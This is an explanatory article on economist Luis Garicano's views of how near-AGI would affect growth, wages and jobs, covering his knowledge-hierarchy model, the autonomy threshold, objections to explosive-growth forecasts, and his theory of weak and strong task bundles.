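# Luis Garicano on the economics of AGI: growth, labor and distribution

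## Who is Luis Garicano, and what ideas does his view of AI rest on?

Luis Garicano is a Spanish economist, a professor of public policy at the London School of Economics (LSE) and a former Member of the European Parliament. He studies how firms divide work among people who know different amounts, and how that division affects wages, productivity and growth. Since 2025 he has applied this research to artificial intelligence (AI), and to how growth, jobs and incomes would change if AI came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

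Garicano expects AI to bring a very large change, though a smaller one than the boldest forecasts predict. In early 2026 he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI is probably as big a revolution as the Industrial Revolution, but for cognitive work. He thinks growth will speed up, but in Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe’s problems?* he called forecasts of more than 20% a year excessively optimistic. He also expects a difficult transition for some workers, but not widespread long-term unemployment.

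Garicano earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1998 and taught at its business school for a decade before moving to the LSE. On his website, he says his research concerns the organization of knowledge, talent and specialization. He also studied earlier digital technologies and found, according to his official LSE biography, *Professor Luis Garicano*, that they raise productivity only when firms also change how they work. He sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2022 for the Spanish centrist party Ciudadanos and oversaw economic affairs for the liberal Renew Europe group. He returned to the LSE in 2023. A year later, he and Pieter Garicano started *Silicon Continent*, a newsletter about why the EU is falling behind Asia and the United States in AI and innovation.

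He has set out his views on AI mainly in these places:

- June 26, 2025: the *Silicon Continent* essay on Europe, about what would hold back growth from AI.
- September 10, 2025: *AI and the Future of Talent*, slides for a conference at the University of Hong Kong.
- September 30, 2025: *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a short paper with a small formal model, written for a volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).
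- Autumn 2025: a long interview with the research group Epoch AI, whose growth forecasts he disputes.
- New Year 2026: *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, career advice in *Silicon Continent*.
- Early 2026: the conversation with Mounk.
- June 2026: the book *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach*, with the economists Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. CAMO (2026), a research centre at the University of Hong Kong, hosted the launch. The three set out the theory in a working paper, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*.
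- July 9, 2026: a talk about the book in Princeton's webinar series, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

### The knowledge hierarchy

Most of Garicano's view of AI goes back to a model he published in 2000 of knowledge hierarchies, organizations in which less expert workers deal with routine problems and pass the hard ones up to experts. A senior lawyer, for example, could do nearly everything her juniors do, and do it better, but her time is scarce, so the firm saves it for the cases they can't handle. Managers knew this practice well before economists modelled it. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

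Ide and Talamàs (2025), two economists at IESE Business School, present the version that matters for AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In the model, every person has one unit of time and an amount of knowledge z, between 0 and 1. Problems vary in difficulty, and nobody knows how hard a problem is before trying it. A worker with knowledge z solves a share z of the problems she meets, and each solved problem is worth 1. When she fails, she can ask an expert, and each question takes h units of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer.

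These two numbers fix the size of a team. If an expert has n workers, they send her n × (1 − z) questions, which take h × n × (1 − z) of her time. She has one unit of time to give, so the firm hires workers until

h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

If workers solve 80% of their problems (z = 0.8), each fails on 0.2 of a problem on average. If each question takes half a unit of expert time (h = 0.5), each worker uses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of an expert's time, so one expert can support ten workers.

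Suppose the expert can solve 95% of problems. The ten workers now complete 95% of theirs, or 9.5 in all, because every problem she can solve gets solved. If all eleven people worked alone, they would complete 10 × 0.8 + 0.95 = 8.95. The arrangement adds 0.55 solely by changing who handles which problem, without anyone learning anything new.

Knowledge also has different effects at the two levels. If the workers improve from 0.8 to 0.9, they ask half as many questions, which frees the expert to support twenty of them instead of ten. If the expert improves from 0.95 to 0.96, the gain applies to everyone she advises. Ten workers together complete an additional 0.1 of a problem, compared with 0.01 if she worked alone. This is why, in the model, pay rises faster and faster towards the top, and why anything that enlarges an expert's team raises her income.

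### Tacit knowledge

The whole structure depends on the assumption that much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by experience and cannot fully put it into words. If they could write it all down, juniors could consult a manual instead of asking them. Garicano gives the examples of a lawyer who learns how to deal with a difficult client and a building contractor who remembers which electrician let him down. Workers therefore have to bring the actual problem to an expert to examine, and the expert's time becomes the bottleneck.

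Older software didn't ease this bottleneck because it could only follow rules that people could write down. Ide and Talamàs argue that AI is different because it learns from examples, as an apprentice does, and picks up patterns that nobody can state as rules. A human expert can also work on only one question at a time, whereas a firm can run as many copies of the AI as its compute (computing capacity) allows.

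Garicano describes AI's access to uncodified knowledge in two ways. In the NBER paper he accepts that AI can acquire tacit knowledge. In the New Year's letter in Silicon Continent he writes that AI supplies codified knowledge but has no meaningful grasp of local knowledge. He also told Mounk that AI will probably never fully learn what people know about one another, partly because employees draw power from that knowledge and will not happily share it. These positions are consistent if AI can acquire only the knowledge that leaves a record. AI can train on millions of contracts and medical scans, but a contractor's grudge against an electrician mostly stays in his head. That boundary can move as firms record more of what their staff say and do, and the case for human work in *Messy Jobs* relies on it staying roughly where it is.

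### What happens when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model by letting every firm rent compute and turn it into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. They assume compute is plentiful compared with human time. They then compare two kinds of AI. Non-autonomous AI can only give advice, so a person has to take on each problem and may consult the AI when stuck. Autonomous AI can also take on problems itself, without needing a person, so it can serve as a worker as well as an adviser.

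This difference reverses who gains. The table gives wages calculated from their equations for a hypothetical economy in which knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, h = 0.5 as before, and a fairly basic AI solves half of all problems. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of real pay.

| Share of problems the person solves alone | Wage before AI | Wage with AI that only advises | Wage with AI that works alone |
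|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 (same as the AI) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

In the first case, the AI only advises. There is more compute than people can consult, and the surplus has no other use, so its price falls to zero. Someone who knows nothing can now take every problem to the AI, which solves half of them, and she keeps the proceeds, so her earnings rise from 0.36 to 0.50. Someone who knows as much as the AI learns nothing from it, but she gains a little because the weakest workers now use the AI instead of human experts, whose help therefore costs less. The experts are worse off because they have lost some of their business to the AI.

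If the AI can work alone, an agent that solves half its problems earns 0.50, so 0.50 becomes the price of renting one. No firm will pay a person of the same ability more than that, so her wage drops from 0.62 to 0.50. The expert does very well because, by the team-size rule, she can supervise four such agents. Together they complete 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 problems, the compute costs 4 × 0.50 = 2.0, and she keeps 1.8. The person who knows nothing loses because the best experts now supervise machines, and she has to rely on less capable advisers.

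So the same AI raises the pay of the people whose knowledge is closest to its own if it can only advise, and cuts their pay if it can work alone. The effect partly depends on how good the AI is. If it solves 80% of problems, even an autonomous AI leaves the least knowledgeable slightly better off than before (0.40), because it gives them good advice at a price they can afford. A person at the AI's own level then earns slightly less with an advising AI (0.88, down from 0.89) and much less with an autonomous one (0.80). Ide and Talamàs prove that anyone with exactly the knowledge of an autonomous AI earns less than before, and that total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises. A government that banned AI from working alone would protect the lowest earners but reduce total output.

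The result has two limitations. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and machines together can do, which rules out unemployment from the start; Garicano drops that assumption in his NBER model. Their paper is also not an independent check on his thinking, because it extends his own framework and they thank him for suggestions that shaped how they present it.

### The autonomy threshold

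Garicano argues that as AI improves, it goes from helping workers to replacing them. This happens in a given job when AI crosses what he calls the autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which it can do that job alone. In the Princeton talk, he compared cruise control, which helps a driver, with a car that drives itself.

In an example Garicano gave Epoch AI, a lawyer uses an AI assistant that drafts well but makes mistakes. She works faster and perhaps better, but she still has to check every draft, so her hours limit the supply of legal work. If the assistant becomes an AI lawyer, reliable enough that nobody checks its contracts, the supply depends on compute, which firms can keep adding, and a lawyer who mainly drafts contracts has to compete with it on price. Garicano expects a sudden jump at this point. In the New Year's letter, he predicted that people who do simple tasks will produce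 and earn more and more until their work is worth "nothing."

"Nothing" overstates the fall in wages in Ide and Talamàs's model. In the table, the wage of the person who matches the AI falls only to 0.50, which is what the AI earns alone. For it to fall to zero, compute would have to exceed the supply of work, a case Garicano takes up in the NBER paper.

In Garicano's sense, an AI is autonomous if it can handle ordinary cases without a person. It may still make mistakes, and it may pass hard cases up to a person, as a junior would. The threshold for autonomy doesn't depend on technology alone. A field that tolerates errors, such as content moderation, reaches it early. Law can put it out of reach altogether, and Garicano's favourite example is the notary, whose signature continental legal systems require whatever a machine can do. In the Markus' Academy talk, he added that the threshold is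 higher for messier jobs, meaning those whose tasks are more interconnected and depend more on relationships.

The claim that the jump will be sudden is Garicano's own addition, and it is less well supported than the rest. Ide and Talamàs treat knowledge and autonomy as separate, so in their model even a mediocre AI can be fully autonomous, and a brilliant one can be limited to giving advice. They compare full autonomy with advice alone but don't describe how AI would move from one to the other, and they add that most real systems fall somewhere between. Legal software such as Harvey already reviews documents largely by itself, but it cannot meet a client or argue in court. A profession might therefore lose its work gradually. Even if each job has a sharp threshold, different jobs would reach it in different years, and national statistics might show only gradual change.

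His account also makes current evidence hard to interpret. If AI helps workers right up to the moment it replaces them, a finding that it helps them today doesn't show whether their jobs are safe.

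## Will AI make economic growth explode?

In June 2025 Epoch AI published simulations in which the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of the tasks people do for pay. At that rate output doubles in under four years. Garicano disputed the forecast six days later, at the start of his essay on Europe. He expects the parts of the economy that AI can't improve to hold growth well below 20%.

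### Epoch AI's forecast

The simulations use Epoch AI's model from *GATE* (2025). In the model, companies spend on chips and research, which gives them better AI and more compute to run it on. The AI can then do more tasks, and copies of it add to the workforce. This raises output, and companies invest part of the increase in more AI.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) trace the result to how much faster an AI workforce can grow than a human one. A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while firms can add AI workers as fast as they can build chips and improve software.

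History gives some support to the idea of explosive growth, because growth has sped up before. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by 2.8% a year in the 20th century, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. A common explanation is that extra output once fed more people, who then had more ideas. That link broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because extra output can pay for more AI workers.

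More recent history is evidence against an explosion. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this point in an article summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). He adds that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

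Potlogea and Ho don't take their numbers literally. Their model's default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the total commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-center project, and they can't fully explain the gap. When they add cautious investors, weaker incentives for research and workers who cannot switch tasks, growth still reaches 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. But the model leaves out the time firms need to adopt a technology, and most of Garicano's objections concern that delay.

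### The Baumol effect

Garicano's first objection rests on the Baumol effect: as some sectors become more productive, a growing share of spending goes to those that can't. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did 200 years ago. Hairdressers haven't become much faster either, yet they earn far more than in 1950 because salons have to compete for staff with industries where productivity has risen. So haircuts get more expensive while manufactured goods get cheaper.

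Since the growth of the whole economy is an average weighted by spending, a sector counts for less as its products get cheaper. As an illustration, suppose AI makes one sector grow by 20% a year while everything else grows by 1%. If the fast sector takes 30% of spending, the economy grows by

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%.

Once its share has dropped to 10%, growth is only

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

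The fast sector is still growing as quickly as before. How long the slowdown takes depends on how sharply prices fall. If each doubling of the fast sector's output, relative to the rest, halves relative spending on it, the drop from 30% to 10% takes about eight years. The Baumol effect therefore leaves room for a boom before growth slows. When Potlogea asked Garicano in the Epoch AI interview whether growth could be much faster for five or ten years, he said he thought it could.

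He expects the brake to be strongest in Europe, where tourism, elder care and public services are a large part of the economy. But those sectors may not stay slow. The economist Arnold Kling, quoted in New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025), sees high potential for AI in health care and education, both classic slow sectors, though he would bet that the gains are at least two or three decades away. People also switch to substitutes. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally Bananas*, points out that people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings for 200 years.

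Dominic Coey (2025) applies the same point to Baumol's own example, noting that few people who want to hear a quartet now hire one. The more a service with slow productivity growth costs, the more an inventor can earn by replacing it. Garicano can reply that some services have no good substitute, but he has weakened that reply himself. His essay on Europe lists elder care among the work that requires human presence, yet he later told Mounk that he might prefer a robot to look after him.

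### Satiated demand

A sector also shrinks as a share of the economy if people have enough of what it makes. Garicano's example is artificial light, which became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s. In the Twitter thread that led to his essay on Europe, he guessed that people use perhaps 100 times more of it.

Lighting is a poor example. Nautilus' *Drowning in Light* reports that the physicist Jeff Tsao and his colleagues studied three centuries of data on lighting across six continents and found that use rises in almost exact proportion as the price falls. If they are right, cheaper light hasn't reduced what people spend on it. Farming, the example Garicano used with Mounk, supports his case better. Farms became vastly more productive, but people can eat only so much, so farming's share of the economy and its workforce both shrank.

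Even where demand runs out, the productivity gain lasts. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, say the light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level but no longer grew faster than before. They contrast this with technologies that have longer-lived effects, and they leave open how much AI will speed up innovation itself.

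Garicano concedes that people may spend more on something when its price falls. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for the engines. Garicano expects something similar in health and energy. If medical scans became very cheap, he suggested in William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, people might have a full-body scan every month. In the illustration above, total growth would rise from 6.7% to 10.5% if the fast sector's share of spending rose from 30% to 50%. So his argument holds only if AI's largest gains come in things people soon have enough of.

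In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas took the lighting example to its extreme. In his model, AI moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to wealthy owners who already have all they want. In one example, output falls by nearly half, although the economy could produce far more than before. Imas doesn't expect this to happen, partly because people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, but he thinks weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

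### Weak links

A weak link is an essential step that limits the whole process no matter how good the other steps are. Economists also call this the O-ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Garicano's usual example is medicine. AI can propose any number of new compounds, but a compound becomes a treatment only after it has passed clinical trials, a regulator has approved it and doctors have learned to use it.

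Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for everything else. If AI cuts discovery time to zero, the drug still takes eight years, so the process is only 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as fast. But AI might also shorten the other eight years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has guessed that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. If that cut the remaining eight years to one, the process would be ten times as fast. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* rejects his guess, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. These calculations measure only how long one drug takes. Even without shortening any trial, AI could increase the number of useful drugs by supplying better candidates to test.

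Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same logic to a whole economy. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, while nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output from one task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes every task a potential bottleneck. At that value, infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output, because software is about 2% of the US economy. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and infinite productivity in all of it would add only 18 or 19% to output.

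That result depends heavily on σ. Epoch AI's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which gives a gain of roughly 85% in the same formula. Potlogea and Ho also report that growth in their model usually still accelerates greatly with much tighter bottlenecks, because AI keeps taking over more tasks. If AI took over every essential task, human labor would no longer be a bottleneck. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) shows that growth would then depend on how fast compute expands.

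Garicano's best answer is that some weak links are waiting rather than work. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whether people or AI run it.

### Institutions

Laws and politics also cause delays. Garicano told Mounk that 23 of 25 London boroughs had started no housing in 2025, and that better technology would do nothing about the neighbors, lawyers and planning rules responsible. His figure is inaccurate, since London has 32 boroughs, and Hughes (2025), in *An astonishing achievement of the British state*, reports that 23 of them had no starts on sites of more than twenty homes in the first half of the year. Smaller projects went ahead. Homebuilding has still collapsed. The think tank Onward counts only 4,170 homes started in London in 2024/25, while the city's population grew by nearly 100,000.

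The essay in Silicon Continent describes two kinds of European rule that could slow AI. Some make it expensive to reorganize work. A Spanish firm that dismisses a large group of workers must pay severance and fund at least six months of help in finding new jobs, so automation may not pay for itself. Others require a person to stay involved. European aviation regulators, for example, recently halted a move towards airliners with a single pilot, on the grounds that current flight systems can't match the safety of a second pilot. Garicano says such rules limit a process to the speed of the slowest human in it, but he gives less weight to their benefits.

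These barriers are good evidence that a given country can miss out on growth, but weaker evidence about the world economy, which Epoch AI's forecast covers, because countries that remove them could grow much faster. Garicano told William Blair that politics and regulation will explain much of the difference in growth between countries.

### How the estimates compare

Published forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which AI continues the automation of the past 70 years and another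 in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have.

| Estimate | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Next ten years | Adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti | AI continues past patterns | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | All machines improve like computers | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Potlogea and Ho | 40% of tasks automated, with added frictions | 12% a year |
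| Potlogea and Ho | 30% of tasks automated, default settings | Over 20% a year |

Garicano takes a middle position. He told Epoch AI that he disagrees with Acemoglu, whose models allow no large growth spurt even in the long run, and he doesn't rule out a very large acceleration. He also expects change to come in jumps. Output in a profession could surge once AI crosses the autonomy threshold, after years of no apparent change.

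Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, which seems to support the cautious side, relies on an unusual source, ChatGPT's research tool, to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. On those estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was actually half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1. Their computer scenario matters just as much for Garicano, because it shows that weak links can hold growth below 20% for years and still allow the fastest growth any rich country has sustained. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

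Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticized an earlier draft of their paper for treating AI much like any previous machine. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers to add to the slowly growing human workforce.

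Garicano already accepts much of the point about digital workers, since his jumps come from autonomous AI. He has a stronger reply on bottlenecks. Research can remove a technical obstacle, but a legal one often protects someone's income, and that person will defend it. For instance, he expects lawyers to press for a rule that every house sale needs a lawyer's signature. This reply works well for licensed professions and planning permission, but not for the many unregulated tasks that are slow only because nobody has yet found a better way to do them.

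### Why people can be better off while GDP falls

Gross domestic product (GDP) mainly counts what people pay for, so it can miss the benefits they get from AI. Garicano told Mounk that he had fixed a broken dishwasher with ChatGPT's help after sending it a photograph. His household was better off, but GDP was lower than if he had paid a repairer.

He extends this to a whole economy with two sectors. Suppose GDP is 100, with people spending 20 on legal and medical services (sector A) and 80 on everything else (sector B). Then autonomous AI provides everything in sector A for free. People are better off because they still get their contracts and diagnoses and have 20 left over to spend. But sector A now adds nothing to GDP because its price is zero. Sector B can't expand immediately, since a neurosurgeon can't quickly become a plumber and a builder has little use for a law firm's equipment.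 Until workers and capital move, GDP is only the original 80 from sector B, and people who used to work in sector A may have no income.

This calculation doesn't adjust for price changes. Most growth figures use real GDP, which does adjust for them and so wouldn't fall just because legal advice became cheaper. Real GDP would fall if people stopped buying legal advice and did the work themselves with AI, as Garicano did with the dishwasher, because statisticians would record fewer legal services.

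Coey's 2025 essay uses the same gap between GDP and welfare to argue against people who expect little from AI because of the Baumol effect. Growth can slow because some things have become so abundant that they cost almost nothing. Garicano agrees that much of the gain will go to consumers without appearing in GDP. Of the brakes he describes, the Baumol effect and satiated demand lower measured growth while people enjoy the cheap output, but weak links and restrictive laws can keep the output from reaching people, as when a drug is held up in trials.

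### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and that one in five US workers now gives AI tasks that would otherwise go to other people. But businesses still have to fit AI into their work, and Garicano told William Blair that he expects the bottleneck to be this implementation, not the language models.

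So far productivity growth has been modest. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% at the end of 2025, but a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, and it rose by 0.2% over a year. Official statistics may miss some of the gain, but not nearly enough to make growth explosive. Epoch AI calculates that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country.

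These numbers fit Garicano's account of slow adoption. They don't refute Epoch AI's forecast, which depends on AI being able to do far more of the economy's work, and they would look much the same shortly before one of the jumps Garicano describes.

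## Will human work keep its value?

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned on Fox News that AI would eliminate as many as half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), he has also said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects AI to automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months.

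Garicano replied in an essay, *The task is not the job*. He assumes for the sake of argument that Amodei and Suleyman are right about the technology, but denies that the jobs would then disappear. Employers pay people to do jobs, which are bundles of tasks. If AI can do one of those tasks, the effect on the job depends on how much it costs to separate that task from the rest.

Garicano and Amodei disagree less about entry-level work than this exchange suggests. Garicano accepts that AI is disrupting junior careers, and junior staff do much of the research, drafting and spreadsheet work that is easiest to split off from the rest of a job. But he concludes that rich economies that can fund the transition will not have mass unemployment across the whole labor market. Unemployment of 20% would prove him wrong, but half of entry-level office jobs could disappear without doing so.

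### Weak and strong bundles

The theory starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist when people could contract with one another for each piece of work. He answered that arranging everything through the market costs too much. The journalist Peter Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, explains that Garicano, Li and Wu ask the same question about a single job. One person diagnoses a patient, files the paperwork and reassures the family because three specialists would have to keep one another informed. Garicano's extreme example is a historian who specializes in May 13, 1775. She might know that day better than anyone, but she would constantly have to consult the specialists on May 12 and May 14.

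A bundle of tasks is weak if splitting it costs little. AI then takes over some of the tasks, leaving the worker with a narrower job and a smaller share of the revenue. A bundle is strong if splitting it costs a lot, so the worker keeps selling the whole service with some help from AI. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, contrasts two of Garicano's examples. A truck driver's job is close to a single task, since other people load the truck and plan the route. A bank's relationship manager has a strong bundle. AI can research a client's finances very well, but she needs to know the findings herself when she meets the client.

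Unpredictable demand makes a bundle stronger, because the firm can't tell in advance which tasks to give to a machine. Wu spent time with a customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialized AI model for two years. The company still relied on people to notice what customers left unsaid and to keep complaints off social media. A senior manager said that switching constantly between AI and human agents would cost too much.

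Bundles are also stronger when doing one task improves another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Finally, a job is hard to split when nobody can credit the result to one contributor. If AI drafts an audit and an accountant signs it, the bank that relies on it wants to know whom to blame for a mistake.

Garicano expects messiness to protect a job only if the work is also cognitively difficult. A receptionist deals with all kinds of visitors, but he thinks a kiosk may replace her because the work demands little thought. Difficulty alone does not protect a job in his theory either. Computers mastered chess early, even though it is extremely hard for people.

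### Why cheaper coordination threatens workers

Garicano and colleagues model a job with two tasks. AI can assist a worker who does both, or it can do one task alone and leave the other to a person. The cost of splitting the job determines which arrangement is better for the firm.

An example shows why this cost matters. Suppose a financial adviser earns $60 an hour and spends one hour analyzing each client's finances and another meeting the client, so each client costs the firm $120. An AI that costs almost nothing halves the time she needs for the analysis, which lowers the cost to $90. If the firm instead leaves the whole analysis to the AI and pays her only for the meeting, it spends $60 plus whatever it loses through missed context and misunderstandings. If it loses $40, splitting the job costs $100, so the firm keeps the job whole. If better software cuts the loss to $10, splitting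 costs only $70, so the firm splits the job even though the AI is no better at analysis.

Each client now takes one hour of the adviser's time instead of an hour and a half. If the firm passes on all of the saving, its price falls by 22%, and clients would have to buy 50% more advice to keep advisers equally busy. If they buy less than that, advisers compete for the remaining meetings and their pay falls. It falls further if the analysis was the part that required expertise, because more people can now do what is left. This is why Garicano said in the Princeton talk, according to Markus' Academy's summary, that the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation.

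Other theorists have found similar effects. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context that people lose between tasks. He also finds that bundling can save an expert's job while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that firms sometimes combine tasks so that a highly paid worker doesn't sit idle during a handover. Once AI does the skilled part and the worker only checks it, her time costs less, so the firm has less reason to avoid the handover.

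A bundle that is strong today may therefore weaken. An AI that has read the patient's record and a transcript of the consultation can also use that context when it reads the scan. The company in Hangzhou keeps its human agents partly because switching is clumsy, and software may fix that. Garicano acknowledges that little good research exists on which bundles will survive. Without a way to measure a bundle's strength in advance, it is easy to call a job a strong bundle just because it still exists.

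Firms also have a reason to break bundles. Garicano and Paul Heaton of the RAND Corporation studied American police departments that adopted crime-mapping computers in the 1990s and 2000s. Departments reduced crime and solved more of it only when they also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders accountable. Garicano expects AI to raise productivity through a similar reorganization of jobs, which he accepts can also push down wages.

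### Three tiers of jobs

In the Princeton talk Garicano sorted jobs into three tiers. The examples here are from Coy's account.

| Tier | What the job rests on | Examples | Share of work Garicano expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clean task with a result that is easy to check | Writing a function for a well-specified program, drafting a routine contract clause | A few percent |
| 2 | A strong bundle of cognitive, social and physical tasks | Nurse, store manager, factory manager | Most careers |
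| 3 | Authority, initiative and relationships | Entrepreneur, senior manager, someone who rebuilds an organization around AI | A double-digit percentage |

In tier 1, AI soon passes the autonomy threshold and the price of the task collapses, unless regulation, rising demand or a preference for human work protects it. AI makes people in tier 2 more productive. It may help those in tier 3 too, but the economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *A big catch-up*, writes that the book predicts no fundamental change in their jobs.

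Much of the reassurance comes from the claim that tier 1 is small, but a recent judgment by Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, suggests that it may be larger. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says that if he ran the council today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff who have doctorates or are working toward one. Advising a government doesn't look like a single clean task. Many of his former colleagues reacted badly, and nobody has tried the experiment. But if he is right, AI can already replace a good deal of expert work inside messy organizations, even if it can't replace the person in charge.

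### Why authority might stay human

Garicano thinks bundles are only part of the case for human work. Organizations consist of people with conflicting goals. Marketers want more advertising, engineers want more compute and lawyers want more checks, so someone has to decide who loses. Contracts can't settle everything in advance. A building contract may set a delivery date in March without specifying what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Economists call the right to settle such unforeseen questions a residual decision right.

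He gives three reasons why people hold these rights. The first is trust, since employees withhold valuable information unless they trust the person who asks for it. The second is liability, since a manager who decides badly can lose her job, her reputation or a lawsuit, while an AI agent has nothing to lose. The third is that people accept decisions they dislike if the procedure seems fair. Garicano therefore sees meetings less as a way to exchange information than as rituals that show everyone has been heard.

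Garicano concedes that AI could in principle acquire authority. But company registries, professional licenses and courts took centuries to develop, and AI has no equivalent. Until it does, he argues, some human will have to hold the residual decision rights.

"Some human" could mean very few people. Companies already answer in court for faults in their machines, so a company could accept liability for thousands of AI agents under one manager. Trust and fair procedure probably protect more jobs, because both require someone to deal with people individually. But if agents replace most of an organization's staff, managers will have fewer disputes between colleagues to settle, and fewer of those jobs will be needed too.

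### Work that customers want a human to do

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects human work to survive mainly because, as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. He calls this the relational sector, and it includes teaching, care, hospitality, crafts and live performance. He compares the shift toward it to the movement of workers from farms to factories and offices. In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that people pay extra for a good that others can't have, but that this premium falls by half if a machine made it.

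Garicano accepts part of this argument but asks what would happen to the office workers, engineers and middle managers who will not become therapists or craft brewers. He expects many of them to keep working in strong bundles and in managing organizations, which he says, without giving figures, is a larger part of the economy than Imas's relational sector.

Imas's argument would still hold if AI became much better. A customer who wants a human singer will still want one when a machine sings perfectly. Garicano's strong bundles last only while AI can't do the whole job, or while law and custom prevent AI from doing it. With full AGI, many of the jobs he expects to last would therefore depend on authority or on the preference for human work that Imas describes. Garicano doubts that people will always prefer a human.

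### Radiologists, travel agents and accountants

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. Yet the US is short of radiologists, and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month. Garicano says this is because reading scans is only part of the job. In the New Year's letter in Silicon Continent, he cites a small 2013 study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it.

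That figure alone doesn't make radiologists' jobs safe. If AI did all the scan reading, the other 64% of the work would remain, so the same radiologists could serve 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times as many patients. Demand would have to grow by 56% to keep them all busy. It might, since Garicano expects people to want many more scans if they become cheap. But part of today's shortage of radiologists comes from an aging population, not from the strength of the bundle.

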